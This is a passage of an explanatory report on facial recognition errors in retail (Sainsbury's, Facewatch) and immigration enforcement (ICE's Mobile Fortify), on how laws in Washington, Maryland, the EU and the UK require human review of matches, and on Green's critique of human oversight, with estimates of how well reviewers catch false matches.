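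In November 2026, Sainsbury's staff in Bromley removed Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, from the store. Head Topics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life* gives conflicting accounts of the cause, describing an incorrect match but also reporting Facewatch's statement that the system had correctly flagged a known shoplifter. Sainsbury's again blamed human error.

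Sainsbury's has a reasonable case for using the cameras. It credits them with a 46% fall in theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour in the shops that have them, and its employees have to deal with the people responsible. But "human error" is a poor defence of the system as a whole, because Sainsbury's promises on its website that trained staff review every alert before acting. If those staff are making the mistakes they are supposed to prevent, the safeguard has failed, even if the software has worked perfectly.

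The company switched the system off in East Dulwich and promised better training. More than 55 shops had the cameras in July, and the company still planned to add them to about 150 more. By October, Facewatch had confirmed that live alerts were running again in East Dulwich, according to TechRadar's *Sainsbury's 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*.

### Mobile Fortify

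US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs. If it finds a match, it returns details such as the person's name, date of birth and immigration status. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) criticised the agency for taking technology meant for the border and using it on the street.

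Identifying someone on the street is harder than at an airport gate, where software can compare a traveller with the passengers expected on the flight. On the street, the officer may have no idea who the person is. The technology news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that the app could draw on about 200 million images. If a scan searched all of them at a false match rate of one in a million, it would return about 200 wrong images on average. To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 20 billion. A search of this size would need a high threshold, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, says it has deliberately set one.

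According to an internal DHS privacy document that 404 Media published in October 2025, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in October 2025 that ICE officials had told him and his colleagues that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said the officials also told them that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. His secondhand account is weaker evidence than a written instruction to officers would be. DHS has defended the app as lawful and accurate, but that defense does not address what an officer should do when somebody produces a document that contradicts the app.

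There is a serious argument for giving a face match some weight against a birth certificate. The certificate has no photograph, so it cannot show that the person holding it is the person it names, while a match does connect a face with a record. But the match may be false, and even a correct match leads to a record that may be out of date, for example if the person has since become a citizen. When the two conflict, an officer should check further, for instance by looking up the certificate, rather than treat the match as definitive.

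In January 2026, 404 Media reported on an Oregon case in which a border agency official testified that officers had scanned a detained woman's face twice and that the app had returned two different names, both wrong. The app's matches are therefore not always definitive. The second scan exposed the problem, but officers who accepted the first result would have had no reason to scan again.

Software had also helped choose the area where officers made such stops. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes another app, Elite, which shows officers a map of people with an "immigration nexus". Officers testified that this could include people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens, and that the app's leads were generally not accurate. In Woodburn, officers ran a van's number plate and linked its owner to a list of targets, then followed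 the van without confirming who was driving. The map and the number plate give an officer little information about the person in front of her, though she might treat them and the face scan as three separate reasons to suspect that person.

On 27 February 2026, federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The injunction concerns arrests without a warrant, not whether officers may scan faces or how far they may rely on a match. Illinois and Chicago had filed a lawsuit that January challenging the use of Mobile Fortify more directly, along with other immigration tactics.

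In *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than 1,000 agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access that month. Local officers have less experience with immigration records than ICE officers do, so they may find it harder to recognise when a result is wrong or out of date.

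### Whether the person on the spot decided

In all these cases a human being stood between the match and its consequences. How much that person could decide varied a great deal.

| | Rite Aid | Sainsbury's (Rajah's case) | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An hour or two at most under company policy, with nothing on comparing faces | The company describes its staff as trained | Unclear how officers learn to judge a match |
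| Time | Enough to look at both pictures again | Enough to look at the alert again | Enough for a second scan in Oregon |
| Authority to disregard the match | Yes, if the employee did not believe it | Yes, since staff review each alert | An officer may put the match above a birth certificate, on Thompson's account |
| Contesting it on the spot | Very difficult, as staff had orders not to reveal the technology | Staff referred him to Facewatch | No right to refuse the scan, and the officer may disregard documents, on Thompson's account |

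Lack of time was the main problem in police stops after live alerts, but not in these cases. The managers who surrounded Rajah could have compared his face with the picture from the alert. Immigration officers who have already detained someone can usually take a few more minutes to check a document. More time would help either group little unless they used it to look for a mistake.

Formal authority was not enough for Rite Aid's employees either. They could reject any match, but they had little basis for judging whether it was right, because they had no training in comparing faces, no score, usually no name and no access to alerts from other shops. The FTC's complaint accordingly charges the company and not the employees. Immigration officers, by contrast, may have the independent evidence that Rite Aid's staff lacked, such as a birth certificate, but if Thompson's account is right, they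 are allowed to ignore it.

People who are falsely matched are often the best source of evidence against the match, because they know who they are and may have documents to prove it. Rite Aid's customers could not explain that the cameras had confused them with someone else, because staff had orders to hide the cameras' purpose. Rajah knew about the cameras but had to prove his identity to a separate company, Facewatch, after he had left the shop. A manager who sends a customer to Facewatch treats the removal as Facewatch's decision, although Facewatch attributes it to the shop's staff.

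Officers were present at every arrest in the Oregon case too. Federal law required them to assess whether each person was likely to escape before officers could get a warrant, and a face scan cannot establish that. The judge concluded that they had probably made arrests without properly making this assessment.

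## What laws require of the human reviewer

In the Oregon case, the law specified what officers had to assess before an arrest. Laws on facial recognition tend to be less specific about what the reviewer of a match must find out. Washington State requires a reviewer with the power to change the decision, and Maryland requires evidence besides the match. The European Union requires two reviewers but allows exceptions for police and immigration authorities.

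### Washington: a reviewer who can change the decision

Washington was the first US state to pass a law regulating facial recognition, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*. The law's section *Meaningful human review* (Washington State Legislature, 2020) requires state and local agencies that use the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to ensure that those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". These include decisions about housing, insurance, jobs, health care and criminal justice, and any that affect civil rights.

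The Washington State Legislature defined "meaningful human review" as review or oversight by at least one person who has the training the statute requires and the authority to alter the decision. The authority requirement is useful because it rules out a clerk who can only pass on the software's answer. But the definition sets almost no requirements for the review itself. The reviewer does not have to compare the pictures herself, record her reasons or look for other evidence. "Oversight" may demand even less than review, and a supervisor responsible for a whole unit could claim to provide it.

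Quartz reads the definition the same way. An agency may use the software to deny someone a loan, a home or a job as long as a trained person can overturn the result. Courts normally follow a statute's own definition of a term, though the word "meaningful" might lead a court to expect more.

The Fargo detective who compared bank footage with Angela Lipps's photographs could have decided not to seek a warrant. With the right training, he would have met Washington's definition, but his review still would not have kept her out of jail.

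The section also does not specify when the review must happen. A later review can correct an agency's mistaken refusal of a benefit, but if police arrest the wrong man, a review the next morning comes after he has spent a night in a cell. Because the duty applies only to decisions with significant effects, it probably does not cover earlier choices, such as putting a suspect's photograph in a lineup, which has no legal effect on him unless the witness picks him.

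### Maryland: evidence besides the match

The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), in force since 1 October 2024, covers only criminal investigations. Police may use a match to help obtain a warrant, and prosecutors may use it at a preliminary hearing, but not at trial. A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Washington's statute also bars police from basing probable cause on a match alone, but Maryland's specifies that the accompanying evidence must be "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification".

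On a strict reading, the other evidence has to establish probable cause by itself. The match could then lead police to a suspect but would add nothing to the case for arresting him. On a looser reading, the match and the other evidence only have to establish probable cause together. The strict reading protects people much better, because the arrest has to be justified even with the match removed from the file.

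The Act also does not say whether a witness's choice from a photo lineup is "independently obtained". It allows for lineups after a match, since it forbids police to tell a witness beforehand that software identified the suspect. Police could argue that the choice is independent because the witness never saw the search result, but the suspect is in the lineup only because of the search. Robert Dillon's arrest rested on a match and a lineup, so its legality under the Act would have depended on this question. Detroit's settlement explicitly requires evidence beyond both.

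In Maryland, a trained person must independently verify a result before police use it for any purpose in an investigation. This review comes earlier than Washington's, and early enough to keep a lookalike out of a lineup. But the Act requires only one reviewer, and it does not specify whether that person must be independent of the software's score, the colleague who ran the search, or both.

The state had 21 months from when the Act took effect, until 30 June 2026, to develop the training. The training must cover cultural diversity and implicit bias, but the Act doesn't mention automation bias. The responsible department must also consider whether any proficiency test is available and relevant, but doesn't have to use one. A test would probably do more good than the training, since Australian passport officers with years of experience did no better than students.

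Some of Maryland's rules protect people even when the reviewer does her job badly. Police may use facial recognition only to investigate listed crimes, most of them serious, and may not use it on live camera footage. They may not search with a sketch, as some British forces have reportedly done with photofits. They may compare a probe image only with driving licence photographs, mugshots or a database whose owner has agreed to rules on collecting images.

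However, the Act covers only technology that a law enforcement agency uses or directs someone else to use. If the bank that gave Kimberlee Williams's name to Maryland police ran its face search on its own initiative, the Act appears not to cover a search like that or to require a trained person to verify the result.

### What happens if Maryland police break the rules

The usual penalty is that the prosecution may not, with some exceptions, introduce a result that police generated in breach of the Act's rules on searches, or any evidence derived from it. This gives police a reason to search only for permitted crimes and in permitted databases. It is less clear that it gives them a reason to have the match verified, because they can generate a result lawfully and then leave it unverified.

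Excluding evidence also does little for someone whose case ends before trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon and Lipps only after both had been jailed. The Act lets people sue an agency to make it comply, but it has no provision for compensation.

Prosecutors must tell the defence that police used facial recognition, which systems and databases they searched, and which results led to further investigation. A defendant like Willie Allen Lynch, who struggled to get information about the search in his case, would learn more under this rule. He might still not see the candidates that police ignored, because those led to no further investigation. These candidates can matter most to an innocent defendant, since one of them may be the culprit.

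The Security Industry Association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024) welcomed the measure as "a carefully crafted compromise". The association, which represents companies that sell security technology, had already adopted the ban on arrests based solely on a match as one of its principles. Its support suggests that vendors do not expect the ban to cost them many sales.

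### The European Union: two people instead of one

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database). The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rules on human oversight as they stood in July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. The high-risk duties for these systems start in December 2027.

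Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not take any action or decision based on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule covers "action" as well as "decision", so unlike Washington's it would apply to approaching somebody in a shop, even if that has no legal effect. It also lists competence separately from training, which is sensible because a trained reviewer may still be bad at comparing faces, but it sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers.

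The article fits a live alert better than a candidate list. It refers to "the identification resulting from the system", and an alert contains an identification. A candidate list contains several similar faces, and a person makes the identification by choosing among them. An agency could count that person as the first of the two required reviewers, or could reasonably conclude that two more people have to check the choice.

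Article 14(5) exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption is not automatic, because a law has to provide for it. But police and border agencies are the main public users of facial recognition, so in a country that exempts them, the requirement applies mostly to private companies. There may not be many private users either. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, writes that some European countries have interpreted data protection law so narrowly that private companies there effectively cannot use the technology.

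The exception is defensible when police use live cameras, because a wanted person may be gone before the second reviewer answers. That reason hardly applies to saved images, since an investigator with CCTV footage from last month can wait an hour for a colleague to look at it.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4) names automation bias and requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware" of this bias. The provider must also enable them to interpret the system's output correctly and to disregard that output. If an officer mistook a similarity score of 93 for a probability, that would suggest somebody had neglected the duty on interpretation.

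Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, training and instructions do not prevent it. A company could satisfy this clause by adding a paragraph to its manual, without changing how reviewers behave.

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires systems to be designed, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. A regulator could cite this requirement to object to a screen that ranks the faces and prints a score beside each one. It could also ask for software that hides the score until the reviewer has entered her own answer and keeps reviewers from seeing each other's decisions, though the provision does not require any of this.

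### Bans on decisions based "solely" on a match

A separate part of the AI Act, Article 5, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists three permitted purposes: finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in urgent cases police may start first if they request approval within 24 hours. Someone outside the police therefore normally decides whether the cameras are needed before they are used. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, ahead of the high-risk duties.

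Article 5(3) adds that no decision with an "adverse legal effect" on a person may rest solely on the output of a live system. Article 26(10) applies the same rule to police searches of saved images. These bans have no exception for police, but they are easier to satisfy than the two-person rule. An officer who looks at the two pictures and agrees with the software can say that the decision no longer rests solely on its output. The word "solely" also allows an arrest based on a match and a lineup. Police could argue that a brief stop in the street, like Shaun Thompson's, has no adverse legal effect, though it is certainly an "action" under Article 14(5).

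The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a separate directive has a similar rule for police. Under both rules, adding a human reviewer takes the decision out of the restricted category, so an agency has a reason to add one even if the reviewer contributes little. In Britain, Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* objects that recent legislation has loosened the limits on automated decisions by law enforcement and removed a duty to keep logs. Without logs, it is harder to tell whether the reviewer did more than click "approve".

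The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Washington | Maryland | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Every result used in a criminal investigation | Every action or decision based on an identification |
| Who reviews | At least one trained person who can alter the decision | One trained person | Two competent, trained people with authority, unless a law exempts police or immigration authorities |
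| Evidence besides the match | Needed for probable cause | Needed for probable cause or a positive identification, and "independently obtained" | A decision with an adverse legal effect may not rest solely on the output |

### How much a second reviewer adds

The volunteers in the 2026 reviewer test accepted 21% of the hardest false matches and 67% of the true ones. At those rates, requiring two independent reviewers to accept a match would let through about 4% of such false matches but only about 45% of true ones.

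The next table applies these rates to 1,000 matches, of which 40 are false. In the fourth row, the second reviewer knows that a colleague has said "same person", and this sways her as much as that label swayed the volunteers in Maryland. In the fifth, she copies her colleague's "yes" half the time and judges for herself otherwise.

| Review | False matches accepted, of 40 | True matches accepted, of 960 |
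|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 960 |
| One reviewer | 8.4 | 643 |
| Two, judging independently | 1.8 | 431 |
| Two, the second swayed as in Maryland | 2.3 | 443 |
| Two, the second copying half the time | 5.1 | 537 |
| Two, the second always copying | 8.4 | 643 |

The second reviewer rejects about 32 true matches for every false one, compared with about ten for the first, because there are fewer false matches left for her to find. That may still be acceptable when the decision is whether to arrest someone. A police force that disagreed could reasonably argue that the rule is disproportionate, but it should produce its own figures, since trained staff may reject far fewer true matches than the volunteers did.

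Seeing the first reviewer's answer does only modest damage if the second reviewer is no more suggestible than the volunteers in Maryland. But those volunteers were judging strangers' answers in a booklet. An officer who works beside a colleague she trusts, or reports to him, may defer much more often. If she copies half of his acceptances, her review loses half of the protection it would have added, and if she copies them all, it adds none.

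Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second does not make their errors fully independent, because some lookalikes would fool almost anybody. Suppose each reviewer has an 8% chance of accepting a false match in three-quarters of cases and a 60% chance in the rest. Each would accept 21% of false matches on average, and both would accept 0.75 × 0.08² + 0.25 × 0.60², or about 9%. That is about twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. For the same average error rate, a second reviewer helps less when the pairs of faces vary more in difficulty.

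The second reviewer should get the whole candidate list and not just her colleague's choice, so that she searches for a match herself instead of being asked to agree with one. When the applicant was missing from the passport lists, participants picked a stranger about 55% of the time. At that rate, two people choosing separately from eight faces would pick the same stranger only about 4% of the time if their wrong choices were spread evenly (0.55² ÷ 8), but about 30% of the time if the same lookalike attracted everyone. Under Britain's procedure for custody photographs, the investigator knows whom the operator picked and is therefore being asked to agree.

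Article 14(5) also does not specify what happens when reviewers disagree. It requires two people to confirm the identification, but does not say that a rejection is final. An agency could use a third person to settle disagreements. At the volunteers' rates, a majority of three would accept 11% of false matches and 75% of true ones, which is better on both counts than a single reviewer. But an agency could also keep adding reviewers until two of them accepted the match. With up to five reviewers, it would get two acceptances for about 28% of false matches, so the two-person rule would protect people less than a single reviewer does. To prevent this, the agency would have to fix the number of reviewers in advance and record every rejection.

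### The plan for a British statute

Britain has not yet put any of these rules into a law on facial recognition. On 4 November 2026, the government published the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its response to a public consultation that closed in February. The government intends to give police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, and to create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

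The Home Office's accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promises independent testing for bias and a legal code of practice. Police would use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force from using it.

The government's announcement does not promise a rule on human decisions. The only mention of them comes from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who supports live cameras "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one". He treats this as settled practice, but the government does not say how the law would ensure it. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* lists limiting police discretion by "defining who makes decisions" among the government's aims at the consultation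 stage. The Police Reform Bill, which will contain the new framework, or the code of practice could still define this.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, acknowledges in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) that people can come to rely on technology without questioning it. He wants the law to state that human operators "retain substantive oversight and are explicitly accountable", and codes of practice to require human authorisation around automated decisions.

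Both parts of Webster's demand are necessary. A law that made operators accountable without giving them time, decent images and the power to say no would create what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer would answer for a threshold that someone else had set. Webster's wider proposals would reduce this risk. They include standards for training and accrediting users, independent evaluation in real operations, and tests of how errors change with the threshold. He also wants an independent regulator to authorise high-risk uses in advance.

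Two weeks after the government's response, Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but complained that it lacked detail. He asked which accountability mechanisms would go into the statute and which into the code, who would judge whether each use of the technology works, and whether the new body would have enough money. He had also watched recent live deployments and found that practice differed between police forces.

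It matters whether the rules on reviewers go into the statute or a code. Big Brother Watch called the response "totally inadequate" because codes of practice offer little legal accountability if police breach them, and said the government should stop expanding facial recognition until the safeguards exist. A written rule already requires police to corroborate a match, but inspectors found investigators who did not know about it. Repeating the rule in a new code would not change much, but adding a consequence for breaking it might, such as Maryland's exclusion of evidence or Detroit's threat of dismissal.

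The government also plans a code for private companies. In Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*, Michael Birtwistle of the institute, which researches the social effects of AI, says it is vital that companies be required to follow the code. Facewatch welcomed the plan. For now, companies make their own promises, such as Sainsbury's assurance that trained staff review every alert.

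### Green's argument against relying on oversight

All these laws assume that a person assigned to catch the software's mistakes can do so. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policies, including bills, guidance documents and laws such as Washington's statute. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular result, such as a reviewer's decision on a match.

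He first claims that the policies lack supporting evidence, and that the great majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Some of the policies mention this research and warn that people rely too much on algorithms, but still prescribe human oversight.

He then argues that ineffective oversight does harm because it makes flawed algorithms acceptable. An agency that could not defend a tool on its own merits can adopt it by promising that a person will check the results. This promise gives the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who did the checking.

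Two examples from facial recognition support the second step of Green's argument quite well. The Home Office responded to evidence of bias in the algorithm for custody photographs by pointing to its trained users and investigators, so the promise of human review helped justify keeping a tool with a known fault. The Pinellas sheriff's office in Florida puts all liability on the officer who misuses a result, which shifts the blame in the way Green describes.

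The evidence for the first step is more mixed. In the 2026 test, untrained volunteers caught about four in five of the most convincing false matches. They could do this because a reviewer can compare the faces directly and see, for example, that only one man has a scar. Many of the algorithms Green discusses instead make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot check by looking.

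People can oversee face matching to some extent. But rejecting four in five false matches is not enough for an agency that promises the public a reliable safeguard, especially when its reviewers also reject a third of the true matches. Experiments also show that people tend to follow a system's wrong verdict when they can see it, and police reviewers usually can.

Green would still allow human oversight and government algorithms, but he proposes that agencies must justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person checking it. Agencies that plan to rely on human oversight should produce evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. All agencies would then have to publish their justification and win public approval before using the algorithm.

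To provide that evidence for face searches, a police force would have to test its own reviewers at its usual threshold and with its usual screens. The test would need to measure how many false matches they catch, how many true ones they reject, and whether the figures differ between groups of people. This is feasible, and the FTC's order already requires a similar test from Rite Aid.

### Replies to Green

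One reply is that a weak check is better than none, since a reviewer who accepts 8 of 40 false matches still spares 32 people some trouble. This answers the first step of Green's argument but not the second. If the agency loosens its threshold because it has a reviewer, it can create more false matches than she removes. Under the earlier estimates, moving from one false match in 100,000 comparisons to one in 1,000 would raise the number of false matches that get past a reviewer from about 2 to about 90 per million comparisons. To avoid this, an agency could choose its threshold as if nobody were going to check the results, and treat whatever the reviewer catches as extra protection.

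Courts can also refuse to accept a promise of human review as a substitute for other duties. In *Bridges*, the judges refused to let South Wales Police rely on its "human failsafe" instead of investigating bias. That ruling makes the second flaw look less inevitable than Green suggests, though it depended on a lawsuit by someone who had the support to bring one.

Gikay, a lecturer in AI and law at Brunel University, argues for regulated use. He is responding to campaigners who want a ban or a moratorium, but part of his case also bears on Green's proposal. He credits the Met's live cameras with more than 900 arrests of wanted people in one year, and argues that bans would have prevented police from gaining this experience and would stop anyone from gathering the evidence that good regulation needs. He wants rules based on results from real operations rather than on "academic theories untested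 in operational environments". He proposes limits on which offences can justify the technology, independent authorisation for some deployments, and a single place for people to complain and seek redress.

Green's rule would work as a moratorium for any agency that lacked evidence about its reviewers. If such evidence can come only from using the system on the public, no agency could satisfy the rule. The delay would also do harm if it kept police from finding dangerous people.

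Much of the evidence can be gathered without stopping members of the public. The volunteers in the 2026 test judged false matches from commercial software, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. A police force could give its own officers the same task, or hide known false alerts among real ones in a trial where no one acts on the results.

Using the technology also produces evidence only if someone records it. The Met has used live cameras since 2016, yet its published figures still provide little information about how well officers judge alerts. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has acknowledged keeping no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition. The 900 arrests show that the cameras find wanted people, but they don't measure how well officers protect everyone else.

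The second stage of Green's proposal, public approval, has a problem that Gikay's objection does not address. People may approve a system without knowing how well its reviewers perform, or may disagree about whether they have approved it. The Home Office found "strong support" for facial recognition in its consultation, and a wish for stronger safeguards. Big Brother Watch called the same consultation "damning" and said the public had raised the alarm about a surveillance state. A law based on Green's proposal would have to name the body that gives approval, such as Parliament or a city council, and require the agency to report its reviewers' error rates to that body before the vote.
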